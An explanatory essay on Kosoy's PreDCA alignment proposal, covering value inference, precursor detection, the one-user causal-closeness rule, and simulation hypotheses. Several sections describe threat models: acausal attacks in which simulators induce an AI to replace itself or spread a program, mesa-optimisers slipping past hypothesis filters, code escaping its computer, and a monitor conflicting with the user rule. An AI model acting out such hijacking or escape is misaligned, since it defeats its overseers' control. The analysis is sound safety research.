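Any compatible pair is enough to compute $\pi$, and a few simple operations turn $\pi$ into each of the absurd pairs, so none of the absurd pairs can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a woman who is trying to keep people safe from one who is trying to hurt them and always fails.

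*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions this result but argues for the opposite conclusion, that behaviour can reveal a utility function. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the absurd pairs all do badly on Kosoy's score. With a reward of zero, every random policy does as well as the operator, so $g$ is 0. The reward for doing what $\pi$ does is the brain-copy goal again, which scores about 0 once simple policies get more weight. With the reversed goals, nearly any random policy does better than the operator, so $g$ is close to 0 and the score is negative.

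The theorem doesn't apply to the score because the score depends on success as well as simplicity. Kosoy is therefore assuming that people want what they are unusually good at getting. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because no observation could establish it, and conclude that value learning needs one. Kosoy's assumption is plausible, but it could be wrong about people whose mistakes follow a pattern.

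Return to the 40 decisions, and suppose now that three of the 30 important ones fell on Friday afternoons, when the operator was tired and let the load swing over people. With coin-toss policies, the numbers come out as follows. (The example is not from either source.)

| Interpretation of her choices | $K(U)$ | $g$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nobody under the load, and made three mistakes | 10 | 17.9 | 7.9 |
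| She wants nobody under the load, apart from three listed occasions | 22 | 30 | 8 |
| She wants nobody under the load, except on Friday afternoons, when the crane should keep moving | 15 | 30 | 15 |

The first two interpretations are nearly equal in probability, and adding a few bits for saying that there are exceptions would put the first one ahead. But tiredness on Fridays is a short pattern, so the third interpretation is easily the most probable. The formula makes it about 140 times as probable that she doesn't mind loads passing over people on Fridays as that she was tired. Favouring simple policies narrows this gap but doesn't reverse it. The Friday clause adds 5 bits to the goal and about 5 bits to the simplest policy that fully satisfies it, so the two roughly cancel and the true interpretation can at best tie.

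Human errors often follow patterns. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for goods. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of such biases must be complex even for someone who knows the policy, because it depends on human judgements about rationality, which vary between cultures and from day to day.

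Kosoy has several answers. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she suspects that much of the research on irrationality would not replicate. Her better argument is that people recognise their irrational behaviour as irrational when they learn about it, and change it unless it is too minor to bother with. This argument fits the measure well because the operator's policy includes what she would do if somebody showed her the Friday records. If she would be horrified and ask for a shorter shift, the goal with the Friday exception fits that part of her policy badly. The argument is weaker where people don't settle on one answer. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing a case for the other side.

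She also thinks that the AI doesn't need a precise answer, because it makes sense to ask what somebody wants only to the extent that they are an agent. If a person is somewhat incoherent, their goals are only approximately defined, and an approximation will do. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this to the sun's centre of mass, which is not exactly defined but is still usable in astronomy. This argument may be too quick, because a person with conflicting wishes may also have views about how to resolve them, and might arrive at something quite definite after long reflection. Their incoherence would then make the AI's task harder and would not excuse a rough answer.

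Even optimal behaviour may not determine a goal. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is exactly optimal for two utility functions, the two must agree locally, up to a change of scale. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked about changing a utility function far from what the policy does, and Kosoy conceded that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". If any utility function is set to zero after an action that the policy never takes, the policy remains optimal. Another commenter found a different kind of counterexample, but it uses a policy too simple to test the case Kosoy cares about most. She thinks other versions of the conjecture might be true.

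The first counterexample is a little worrying for PreDCA, because the AI is supposed to be more capable than the operator and will consider plans she would never choose. Her behaviour gives the least evidence about her goals in those cases. The complexity penalty offers some protection, since a clause about an action nobody takes requires extra bits, but a short clause requires only a few.

### Thoughts as part of the policy

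So far the operator's policy has consisted of button presses, which would mean that her goals depend only on her outward behaviour. Kosoy says, however, that the physicalist $g$ is "far from purely behaviorist". It depends on the program's source code as well as its policy, though Kosoy considers this a fairly minor difference because the code is mainly used to locate the agent in the world.

The more important difference is what counts as an action. Her agents can choose which programs to run on a computer. Their policies cover these choices as well as their movements, so a policy partly describes what the agent is thinking. For a human, the computer would be some part of the mind. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* speculates that a version of ADAM for such agents would treat some of a person's inner life as inputs and outputs to and from this computer. Two operators who press the button at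 the same moments could then have different policies, and so different goals. If the tired operator tries on Friday afternoon to work out whether anybody is under the load, and gets it wrong, her thoughts provide evidence of the mistake that her button presses don't.

This only helps if the AI can't invent convenient thoughts for the human. Kosoy therefore requires that the computations an agent supposedly runs on its computer really occur in the physical world, which the AI can check with the bridge transform. She isn't sure this condition is strong enough, because it doesn't establish that those computations cause what the agent observes. She also suggests a possible penalty for complicated accounts of how the inner computer works.

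It is also unclear where the operator's boundary $\lceil G \rceil$ lies. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether a human's inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle contractions, or voltages at the surface of the brain or the cortex, and whether the inner monologue counts. The hope is that nobody will have to decide, because the AI can search the running programs for the sequences of computations that score highest as agents. Kosoy says she doesn't know how this would work for humans in practice.

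### A causal test for agency

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Testing for this requires a causal model that includes how each part of the system responds to changes elsewhere, and experiments, real or imagined, that alter those responses. It doesn't require description lengths or random policies.

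If an electrician rewires the red button so that it speeds the crane up, the operator will stop pressing it when people are below once she knows, so she passes the test for agency. The rock fails because it does the same thing however its surroundings work. A thermostat is less clear. If turning on the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on, which suggests that it isn't an agent. But an engineer designing the thermostat for such a heater would have wired it the other way round, so a model that includes her design work might give the opposite answer.

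The two criteria overlap, because Kosoy's policies already specify what the operator would do on learning about the new wiring, so a program that adapts well across many such cases will also tend to have a high $g$. The causal test might be easier to apply to real systems, because experiments can show whether something adapts, while nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. It might also help with the Friday problem, since tiredness would go on producing the same lapses even if they made the operator lose something she plainly cares about. But PreDCA needs the operator's full utility function, not just a list of agents and the things they respond to, because to act for her, the AI has to know how she would trade a day's delay against a small risk to somebody on the ground.

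## How the overseer is picked out among the agents upstream

Once the AI has scored the running programs, it has a long list of agents and a rough idea of what each wants. The operator is on the list, but so are her employer, her cat and everybody else on Earth, and nothing marks her as the person in charge. PreDCA finds her by cause and effect. The AI lists its precursors, sets aside those of the wrong kind and, in a refinement Kosoy added later, picks the one with the closest connection to itself.

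### Precursors

Let $G$ be the AI's program, $H$ another agent, and $\Theta$ a hypothesis about the world. Kosoy defines $H$ as a *precursor* of $G$ if $H$ could have followed some policy $\sigma$ that would have kept $G$'s source code from running:

$$H \text{ is a precursor of } G \text{ in } \Theta \iff \exists\, \sigma:\ G \text{ does not run in } \Theta \mid (H \text{ follows } \sigma).$$

To apply the test, the AI keeps only the part of $\Theta$ in which $H$'s outputs agree with $\sigma$, applies the bridge transform to that part, and checks whether its own source code still runs. If the operator started the AI with a switch, the AI's code would never have run under a policy of leaving the switch alone, so she is a precursor.

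(Under the original bridge transform the AI can never be sure that a program is not running, so the test would presumably have to be whether $\Theta$ stops implying that $G$ runs. The conservative transform lets the AI apply the definition literally.)

### When the hypothesis already includes the AI's creation

The test fails in what should be the easiest case. The AI already exists when it applies the test, and a good hypothesis may well imply that the operator turned it on. Let her program output 1 if she flips the switch and 0 if she doesn't, and let $\Theta$ give weight only to the pair (1, AI running). To consider what would have happened if she hadn't flipped the switch, the AI has to delete everything in which she outputs 1. This leaves only a contribution with total weight zero, which is the infra-Bayesian equivalent of a contradiction.

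One reader objected that the definition seems to fit a creator, since $G$ wouldn't run if $H$ had chosen not to create it. That is true in the real world, but this $\Theta$ contains no information about what happens if the switch stays off. Kosoy replied that it isn't clear what to do with the empty result. She calls this kind of counterfactual "hard", and it makes sense only if the hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty about what $H$ does. An agent can safely assume such uncertainty about its own future actions, but not about other people's past actions.

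Making $\Theta$ uncertain about the operator causes a different problem, because the AI judges its actions by the worst case. If $\Theta$ leaves it completely open whether she flips the switch, the worst case can be that the AI never exists, which no action by the AI can improve. The hypothesis then gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another, and Kosoy considers it effectively falsified.

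Kosoy sees a possible solution if the operator's decision depends on what the AI would do. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a predictor decides how much money to put in a box by forecasting the player's choice. An operator who turned on the AI only because she had correctly predicted that it would behave well would be in the predictor's position. The AI's policy would then affect whether it exists, so the hypothesis would remain useful and the test would work. But most operators can't predict a capable AI that well. Kosoy also suggests that hypotheses which fix the operator's behaviour might have such long descriptions that they hardly matter, though "she turned it on" seems to need few bits.

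Her more general fix uses *soft counterfactuals*. The AI considers $\Theta$ together with its coarsenings, which are vaguer hypotheses that allow everything $\Theta$ allows and more. It weights them by its simplicity prior, so a coarsening matters only if it isn't much more complicated than $\Theta$. In the example, one coarsening is that the AI runs if the overseer flips the switch and doesn't run otherwise. This allows both (1, AI running) and (0, AI not running). Deleting the first pair leaves the second, so the AI detects the overseer.

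However, the coarsening has to be vague about the right thing. A still vaguer hypothesis, with an even shorter description, might contain no information about what makes computers run. Under that hypothesis, the AI's code could fail to run no matter what anyone did. If that were enough to pass the test, people with no connection to the AI would count as precursors. So a finished definition would probably have to check that the choice between $H$'s policies affects whether the code runs.

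Kosoy has also proposed what she considers a more elegant definition of causation between programs, which applies the bridge transform twice. The first application determines which programs are running. The AI then keeps only the facts about a chosen set of programs $Q$, such as its own source code, and treats them as though they were the physical state of the world. The second application finds the programs whose outputs make a difference to those facts. If $\Delta$ is the set of possible outputs for the programs in $Q$, the steps are

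$$\square(\Gamma \times \Phi) \to \square(\Gamma \times 2^\Gamma \times \Phi) \to \square(\Gamma \times 2^\Delta) \to \square(\Gamma \times 2^\Gamma \times 2^\Delta).$$

If $Q$ contains every program, the procedure returns the list of all running programs, as it should. There are two natural ways to do the middle step, and Kosoy wasn't sure which is correct.

This version never produces an empty hypothesis, but it seems to make the opposite mistake when $\Theta$ fixes somebody's behaviour. Just as 2+2 counts as running wherever the AI is certain of the answer, a baker in another country would count as a cause of the AI if $\Theta$ fixed what the baker would do this morning. One of Kosoy's main concerns about PreDCA was that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes. She said that gaining enough confidence in it would take mathematical research on several agents in one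 physicalist world.

### Agents the AI could create

The AI can never detect an agent as a precursor if that agent's existence depends on the AI's own policy. Suppose the AI might build a second AI to manage deliveries. The first AI looks for precursors without assuming any particular policy for itself, so the hypothesis leaves open whether the delivery program runs. The bridge transform therefore doesn't list that program as running, and an agent must be on the list to be a precursor.

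An AI that could create its own precursors would have an incentive to build an overseer who is very easy to satisfy. The definition of a precursor excludes such an overseer, along with the AI's copies and successors, so the designers don't need a separate rule against each.

### Too many precursors

Even excluding the AI's own creations, the definition admits far too many agents. The operator's cat is a precursor because it could have gnawed through the power cable. A distant alien civilisation is one too, if it could have invaded Earth long ago. Kosoy notes that without further narrowing, the AI might assist any human who ever lived, and maybe some hominids.

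The definition is broad because it requires only that some policy open to the agent would have prevented the AI from existing. The agent need not have wanted to prevent the AI, known about it, or been at all likely to follow that policy. A plumber who could have flooded the server room therefore counts as a precursor, just as the engineer who wrote the code does.

PreDCA's second step, classification, sorts precursors into three groups: benign, irrelevant and malign. It should classify humans as benign, and ordinary non-human agents in the AI's past, such as a cat, as irrelevant. The malign group is mainly for agents that might be simulating the AI's world to deceive it. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor, ignores irrelevant precursors, and combines the utility functions of the benign ones.

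Kosoy suggested several sources of information for the classifier. One combines $g$, the measure of how well an agent pursues its goal, with the computing resources the agent uses. A cat should fall below the human range and a superintelligence above it. A rough model of humans based on neuroscience and whatever people know about other AIs might also help. But she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because it needs inputs from outside computer science.

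In Kosoy's first outline of the procedure, the AI discards a hypothesis if any precursor is definitely neither a human, an animal nor a previously created AI. If a real alien civilisation could have invaded, it would be such a precursor, and the AI would discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy's fuller account avoids this by requiring that non-human agents in the AI's real past count as irrelevant. The classifier then has to distinguish aliens who merely exist from aliens who are running a simulation, and both might be far more capable than humans.

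In a later reply to Soto, Kosoy said that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary. Even a perfect classifier based on such a model would leave most of the problem unsolved, since it could tell humans from other agents but not the operator from other humans.

### Measuring closeness

To find one particular person, Kosoy proposed measuring how closely each agent is connected to the AI. The AI imagines taking a random action at some point in its own history, and calculates how much information that action $A$ would share with another agent's observations $O$ over some period. The standard measure for this is mutual information:

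$$I(A;O) = \sum_{a,o} p(a,o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,o)}{p(a)\,p(o)}.$$

The action has to be random because two agents can be correlated without affecting each other. If the AI and a woman across the street both react to the same fire alarm, their behaviour will match. But if the AI sends a random message, her behaviour can't depend on it unless the message somehow reaches her.

Suppose the AI displays one of 16 equally likely messages. The operator reads the screen, so her observations determine the message exactly, and the mutual information between the two is 4 bits. Somebody who learns only whether the message was one of eight warnings gets 1 bit, and somebody who learns nothing gets 0. The AI can apply the same test in the other direction by randomising the operator's actions and measuring their effect on its own observations.

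These measurements define two cones, similar to the light cones in physics, which show which events can influence which. The future cone starts when the AI starts and contains every point in other agents' histories that the AI could have affected. The past cone ends at a time $t$ in the AI's history and contains every point that could have affected the AI by then. An agent with a point in both cones can be affected by the AI and affect it in return by $t$.

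The lowest $t$ at which an agent enters the overlap is roughly how long its first exchange with the AI takes. An operator at the terminal might read a message and type an answer within five seconds. An exchange with aliens at the nearest star, just over four light years away, would take more than eight years even if they replied instantly. Kosoy says that, to a first approximation, the user is the precursor with the lowest $t$.

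Information flow from the AI to the user is easier to measure than flow from the user to the AI. The user can see every symbol the AI displays, so her observations carry nearly the maximum possible information about its actions. But the AI's sensors don't record every nerve signal that leaves her brain, so it is less clear how much information about her actions reaches the AI. Kosoy therefore suggested fixing $t$ at a value where only the user should be in the overlap, then choosing the agent that stays there under the highest mutual information requirement.

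Kosoy thought this would reduce the reliance on the classifier, but the classifier is still needed. Mutual information doesn't depend on understanding. A cat sitting on the operator's desk receives much the same light from the screen as she does, so its observations might also carry the full 4 bits. If it walks across the keyboard, it also completes an exchange with the AI. The AI can exclude the cat only by some other criterion, such as its agency score.

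### Exactly one user

The rule that selects the nearest agent selects one even when every candidate is poor. Kosoy described a stricter rule in her discussion with Soto, who worried that a simulator might arrange to be nearer to the AI than the human is. The designers choose a threshold, and every agent closer than the threshold counts as a user. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one.

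*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adopts this rule for superimitation, whose specification doesn't include a search for precursors. The AI "wakes up in a room with the user", who can see all of its outputs on a terminal, while the AI observes many of her outputs, for example through a camera. This creates a short, tight causal loop early in the AI's history that it shares with no other agent. Under each hypothesis, the AI lists the agents, uses this loop to identify the user, and discards the hypothesis unless exactly one agent fits.

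The rule depends on who else is in the room. A footnote warns that the designers would have to set the agency threshold correctly and make sure that there are no other agents present, or risk an AI version of *The Fly*. (In that film, a scientist tests a teleporter on himself without noticing that a fly has got in, and comes out as a mixture of the two.)

This condition may be hard to reconcile with ordinary safety measures. Developers can have a second AI read everything a new model produces and block anything dangerous. This monitor could respond within milliseconds, before the operator had finished reading. It might also be a more capable agent than she is, so a minimum agency score wouldn't exclude it. The original PreDCA's classification step could have excluded it as a previously created AI, but the later specification doesn't list that step. The designers would have to remove the monitor,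 make sure it doesn't count as an agent, or restore something like the classifier.

Counting users also requires a way to count agents. Many programs are equivalent to the operator's, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests choosing between them by the length of their descriptions. It also discusses the idea that a person is several agents sharing one brain, and responds that they might cooperate well enough to behave as one, or that the framework might need extending. This matters more under the one-user rule, because an AI that found two agents in the operator's head would discard every hypothesis in which she appears.

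Discarding a hypothesis is also drastic if the hypothesis is true. For example, a colleague might join the operator at the terminal on the first morning. The AI gives 90% probability to both being there, 8% to the operator being alone, and 2% to the colleague being alone. The one-user rule discards the first hypothesis, which is true, and the AI rescales the other two to 80% and 20%.

More evidence wouldn't correct this, because hypotheses containing both people stay excluded however well they predict what the camera records. The error also affects more than whom the AI serves, since an AI that plans only for worlds containing one of them might move a crane without allowing for the other. The rule seems safe only if the designers can guarantee that there is exactly one user within the threshold.

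### Four people in one laboratory

The following example and the conclusions drawn from it are not Kosoy's. Before sending the AI to the building site, its developers start it in a laboratory at 9:00 on a Monday. Four people have some connection with it:

- The operator starts it and works at the terminal until the evening.
- Her replacement takes over at 21:00.
- An intruder breaks in at 2:00 on Tuesday and begins typing.
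- The manager is responsible for the project and has authority over both members of staff, but learns about the AI only from a weekly summary, which he reads and answers on Friday at 17:00.

All four are precursors. The operator could have left the switch alone, the manager could have cancelled the project, the replacement could have come in early and cut the power, and the intruder could have broken in a week sooner. All four are also human, so a perfect classifier would put them in the benign group.

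| Person | First exchange complete after about | All human precursors | Nearest precursor | One user within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5 seconds | counts | selected | selected |
| Replacement | 12 hours | counts | no | no |
| Intruder | 17 hours | counts | no | no |
| Manager | 4 days and 8 hours | counts | no | no |

The original rule combines the utility functions of all human precursors, so it includes the intruder on the same terms as the manager, along with a large part of humanity. The other two rules both select the operator. But if the designers had set the threshold at 13 hours, the replacement would also count as a user and the AI would discard the true hypothesis.

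Encouragingly, the intruder who breaks in on Tuesday doesn't become the AI's user, because the rule refers to the AI's early history and he can't change who was at the terminal on Monday morning.

If he had instead broken in before 9:00 and started the AI himself, he would have been the only person within a minute of it. With exactly one user, the hypothesis would pass, and the AI would try to find out what he wants and act on it. The measurement doesn't distinguish him from the operator, since both read the screen and typed a reply. If he had forced her to sit beside him, there would be two users, and the AI would discard the true hypothesis.

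The manager has the best claim to give the AI orders, but no limit can select him alone, because any limit long enough to include him also includes the operator. Requiring more mutual information doesn't help, because his summary contains much less information than the operator's screen. He can become the user only by sitting at the terminal when the AI starts and keeping everyone else out of range.

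Causal closeness therefore measures access to the AI, and the agent with the most access is the one with authority only if someone has arranged it that way. Similarly, assuming that a car belongs to whoever was in the driver's seat when the engine first started would often identify the right owner, but in many cases it would pick a factory worker.

In Kosoy's defence, the designers are supposed to ensure that there is only one user in the room. They choose the person, lock the door and start the AI, which then uses the causal test to find that person. A test that referred directly to authority would be much harder to define than one based on closeness, which uses only probabilities and times. Whether somebody may give orders depends on contracts, job titles and laws, and the AI would need an exact account of these in terms of running programs.

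But authority also changes after the first morning. The replacement is entitled to run the AI at night, and the company might dismiss the operator on Wednesday. Neither changes the causal loop by which the AI identified her. The AI would take instructions from the replacement or the manager only as far as the operator's goals favoured it. A conscientious operator would probably want the AI to listen to them, but the manager's authority over the AI would then depend on his employee's values.

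The AI could instead serve the group. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves the extension to groups to the reader. It also speculates that this extension might be unnecessary, because the AI itself could help all the agents who could affect the creation of this or similar AIs to cooperate. That would give the manager and the replacement some influence without requiring them to be in the room. But "could affect the creation" is close to the definition of a precursor, so those agents would also include the intruder.

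## Hypotheses in which the wrong agent is taken for the overseer

The AI uses a hypothesis about the world to measure which agent is closest to it. If that hypothesis is false, the AI can apply the definition of a user perfectly and still serve the wrong agent. The main danger is a *simulation hypothesis*, in which another agent computes the AI's entire world, including the building site and the operator. That agent is a precursor of the AI because it could have decided not to run the computation. It might also be able to react to the AI's outputs faster than any human could.

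### Why simplicity can favour a simulation

The argument comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Kosoy told Filan that it sounds absurd but that she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

The argument starts from the bridge rules that a Cartesian AI needs to translate physics into its own inputs. If the ordinary view of the world is right, those rules must single out one camera on one building site, which takes a very long description. Suppose that another universe has fairly simple laws and contains intelligent agents who want to influence ours. They work out that people here are building a powerful AI, simulate what it would see, and record the results somewhere easy to describe in terms of their own physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins. The bridge rules for reading those spins could be much shorter. In Kosoy's illustration, the simulation hypothesis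 is 100 bits shorter overall. Each bit saved doubles a hypothesis's prior probability, so the AI would consider the simulation $2^{100}$ times as likely as the true hypothesis.

Under the ordinary hypothesis, a Cartesian AI has to accept as a brute fact that its inputs come from this particular machine and not from another agent or a clump of dust in outer space. The simulation hypothesis explains this by supposing that the simulators chose a machine worth attacking.

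Once the AI believes this, the simulators control what it expects to happen. Their hypothesis is refuted when the AI sees that a prediction was false, but one false prediction may be enough. They could make the AI expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program of their choosing, and something horrible if it doesn't. The new program would already be running by the time the prediction proved false. Filan added a version in which the AI expects disaster if it ever departs from an exact set of instructions, so it never departs from them and never finds out that the threat was empty. An AI that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, because the simulators can make it issue whichever forecast will do irreversible damage in our world.

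This is called an *acausal attack*, because the simulators send no signal into our universe and influence the AI only through its reasoning about them. Ordinary experience may not make the AI less vulnerable. One commenter on Christiano's argument pointed out that when an intervention fails to match reality, the simulators can abandon that simulation and use the same computing power for a new one that agrees with everything the AI has seen so far.

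Another reader found it hard to imagine believing any argument of this kind with more than 95% confidence. Kosoy attributed that reaction to our ignorance of *metacosmology*, roughly the study of what other universes there are and who in them might be running simulations. She asked the reader to imagine that metacosmology, and nothing else, could explain the exact values of some physical constants. In her running thread of short posts, Kosoy notes that designers who understood metacosmology might in principle build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but she thinks this could be very difficult.

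### What a simulator gains from PreDCA

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel's framework, removes the largest of these advantages. The AI locates itself within a description of the whole universe, so a simulation hypothesis gains no weight from having shorter bridge rules. It could still gain some in other ways, such as by explaining the physical constants.

PreDCA makes any remaining weight on these hypotheses more dangerous, though. The simulators in Christiano's argument have to manipulate the AI with false predictions. With PreDCA they might not have to, because the AI would identify them as its precursors, infer what they want and try to provide it. Suppose they want a certain program copied onto every computer within reach. The real AI on the building site runs the same code on the same inputs as the simulated one, so it would start copying the program in the real world.

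The simulators' influence would depend on how probable the AI considers the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy's outline offers two ways to combine the goals the AI finds under different hypotheses. The AI can put the utility functions on a common scale and merge them, or it can choose its policy by a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by prior probability. Either way, a simulation hypothesis with most of the weight would largely determine what the AI does.

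### Discarding hypotheses with malign precursors

PreDCA's original defence is the classifier, which should recognise a simulator as malign so that the AI can discard the hypothesis. Kosoy asks only that most malign simulation hypotheses, by probability, contain at least one precursor that the classifier labels as malign.

Whether catching "most" of these hypotheses is enough depends on how probable they were to begin with. Suppose that together they are 1,000 times as probable as the truth, and that the classifier catches 99% of them, weighted by probability. The remaining 1% is still 10 times as probable as the truth, so the AI remains about 91% confident that it is in a simulation. If they were $2^{100}$ times as probable, the classifier could miss only one part in $2^{100}$ without leaving the rest more probable than the truth. The classifier is therefore enough only if physicalism has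 already removed most of their advantage in probability.

Kosoy hoped that the same filter would also solve the problem of *mesa-optimisers*, optimisers that can arise inside an AI during training and pursue goals of their own. An AI that plans with a model learns hypotheses about the world and computes a policy from them. She suspects that computing the policy can't create a mesa-optimiser, because it involves control and no learning. She therefore argues that in PreDCA any mesa-optimiser would have to be part of a hypothesis, and that a plausible physicalist hypothesis containing one would have to look like a malign simulation hypothesis. An AI that discards malign simulation hypotheses would then discard mesa-optimisers too.

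This argument depends on keeping learning and planning separate. Kosoy concedes that modern reinforcement learning often mixes them, for example by training a function that estimates how valuable each situation is. She would count such a function as part of the hypothesis. That keeps the argument consistent, but the function doesn't describe a universe, and it isn't clear how the AI would search it for precursors.

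She extends the argument to programs that might break out of the computer running them. If such an attack requires the AI to run a dangerous computation on an external machine, some hypothesis must have implied that the AI should run it. Discarding that hypothesis in time would prevent the attack.

### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy later suggested that PreDCA might not need the filter. Her reasoning builds on Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that two rational people who start from the same prior can't disagree once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows, and so on.

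Kosoy regards the acausal attack as a case where such agreement fails. The AI and the operator live in the same world and see much the same evidence, but the AI concludes that it is in a simulation, while the operator correctly does not. This can happen because a Cartesian agent's prior is defined from its own point of view. In Kosoy's example, someone in the role of a "Holy One" may find it convincing that simulators have taken an interest in them, while a milkmaid will doubt that anyone would target her.

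A physicalist agent gives its own position no special status, so Kosoy conjectures that two such agents would end up with compatible beliefs. She lists these conditions:

1. They share a physical universe.
2. They have a tight causal relationship, in which each can see what the other sees.
3. Neither has a privileged location in that universe.
4. They start from similar or compatible priors.
5. They have similar utility functions, though this may not be necessary.

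The translation between their points of view could be as complicated as one likes.

Part of her reasoning concerns what a simulation has to contain. Suppose simulators want to fool the AI on the building site indefinitely. The AI talks to the operator every day and watches her through a camera, so the simulators have to compute her answers, her expressions and her reactions to whatever the AI does. If they do this in enough detail, the simulation contains the operator too. The simulation hypothesis then explains the operator's experience as well as it explains the AI's, so if the AI finds it plausible, she should too.

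If the conjecture holds, every hypothesis the AI settles on will contain the operator, in a causal relationship that identifies her as the user. The AI might still believe that it is in a simulation, but it would be trying to help the simulated operator, which in reality would amount to helping the real one. A mesa-optimiser could survive only as a hypothesis that the operator should also believe and under which the AI still serves her.

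That keeps her as the user, but it may not protect her interests. If she and the AI both came to believe in simulators who punish disobedience, an AI acting faithfully for her might give in to them. Kosoy considers something similar when she says that anyone who studies metacosmology would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from potential simulators.

Some of the conditions are also hard to meet. The AI will probably see a great deal that the operator doesn't, and the argument only works if she reasons as a physicalist, which Kosoy and Appel had acknowledged people may not do perfectly.

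The fifth condition could make the argument circular. PreDCA is meant to give the AI the operator's goals, but if the theorem applies only to agents that already have similar goals, it assumes that PreDCA has succeeded. Kosoy acknowledged that this might reduce the argument to a "useless tautology", but she saw a possible way out by analogy with FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Although each of two FairBots needs a proof about the other, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both will find their proofs and cooperate. Kosoy has not shown that anything similar works for shared goals.

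No proof of the agreement theorem seems to have appeared. In April 2022, Kosoy told Filan that she "kind of" conjectured it. In the funding proposal for her research group, Kosoy says the theory will eventually make it possible to prove formally that alignment protocols work. One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* guessed that some variant of superimitation could become provably aligned "given enough time", under assumptions about human psychology.

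### Simulators who compete with the user

Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, accepted for the sake of argument that every mesa-optimiser is an acausal attacker, but questioned whether this helps much. The AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses to find the true one. Its hypotheses determine its actions, so this space might be as large as the space of possible programs for the AI. The original problem was to pick a safe program, and he saw no reason why picking safe hypotheses should be easier. He also doubted that a model of human cognition would help much, because the search could find attackers that closely resemble humans.

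By then Kosoy was relying on the tight causal loop between the AI and its user instead of such a model. Soto asked why a simulator couldn't create an even tighter loop. The simulator could make microscopic changes to the simulated world in response to each of the AI's actions, and read the AI's outputs before the simulated operator does, perhaps just by slowing the simulation down.

This wouldn't be enough under the one-user rule, because the simulator and the operator would both be within the closeness threshold and the AI would discard the hypothesis. Soto saw that the simulator might therefore try to get inside the threshold while pushing the operator out of it.

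Kosoy answered that this is impossible because the simulation must match what the AI would observe in the real world, or the AI will reject it. If the real operator answers a message within five seconds, the simulated one must too. The simulator therefore has to compute the AI responding to the operator responding to the AI, and it can't loosen that feedback loop.

Soto pointed out that the AI can check only what it can observe. It doesn't know every detail of the operator's brain, so a simulator could alter some of those details and slow the flow of information a little. Kosoy replied that a small delay would leave the operator inside the threshold. This seems right if the designers leave a reasonable margin. With a threshold of a minute and a normal reply time of five seconds, the simulator would have to add about 55 seconds of delay, without the AI noticing, to push the operator past the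 threshold.

She then raised a more serious problem herself, which is that the simulation might contain only a coarse-grained version of the operator, detailed enough to produce what the AI sees but too rough to register as an agent. The table applies the one-user rule to the main cases, though Kosoy doesn't lay them out this way.

| Hypothesis | Agents within the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
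| No simulation | operator | AI serves the operator |
| Detailed simulation, simulator can't intervene once it starts | operator | AI serves the operator |
| Detailed simulation, simulator reacts quickly | operator and simulator | discarded |
| Coarse simulation, simulator can't intervene once it starts | none | discarded |
| Coarse simulation, simulator reacts quickly | simulator | AI serves the simulator |

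The case in the last row is the dangerous one, and it arises partly because the bridge transform doesn't count a rough prediction of the operator as the operator. If a simulation only predicts her typing and her appearance on camera, the AI would find nobody at the simulated terminal.

Kosoy suggested two possible solutions. One is to define a "coarse-grained agent" and allow such agents to be users, so that the AI would count two users in the last row and discard the hypothesis. This might cause problems in the real world, where a chatbot trained to imitate the operator could count as a second user. The other possibility is that no special definition is needed, because anything that imitates an agent well enough has to be an agent with similar goals. That is plausible for a simulation that must keep up the imitation through years of unpredictable conversation, but less so for a short one,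 and the attack Kosoy described to Filan has to last only until the AI does something irreversible. She said that settling this would probably require more of the mathematics.

The agreement conjecture has the same gap. Its argument that the operator should share the AI's beliefs applies only if the simulation really contains her, and Kosoy listed coarse simulations as an unresolved exception to this conjecture too.

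### Optimisers in the updating procedure

Soto also questioned Kosoy's claim that mesa-optimisers can exist only inside hypotheses. He agreed that this would hold for an AI that searched every hypothesis by brute force, because that procedure is too simple to contain one. But a practical AI would need shortcuts for updating its beliefs, and a mesa-optimiser could arise within those. It could then favour hypotheses that model the operator slightly wrongly, with errors chosen to change what the AI does. Checking each hypothesis for malign precursors wouldn't reveal this mesa-optimiser, because it would be outside the hypotheses.

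Kosoy rejected the assumption that the AI would rely on complicated shortcuts. She wants it to use an algorithm that provably converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, though she would accept a well-supported mathematical conjecture in place of a proof. She gave the example of support vector machines, a standard method for classifying data, for which such proofs exist. To deal with programs that might hack the AI's own computer, she hopes to give the AI realistic prior beliefs about the side effects of running code, so that it recognizes the danger without avoiding computation altogether. Conventional security would make that balance easier to find.

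Soto also had doubts about the search, because he thought attacks were too varied, and the space of hypotheses too vast, for any procedure designed by humans to exclude every attack. Kosoy gave a similar answer, pointing to cryptography, where protocols resist every attack in an enormous space of possible attacks, provided that their assumptions hold and certain widely believed conjectures are true. Soto accepted this and said he had overlooked the role of mathematical guarantees in her plan.

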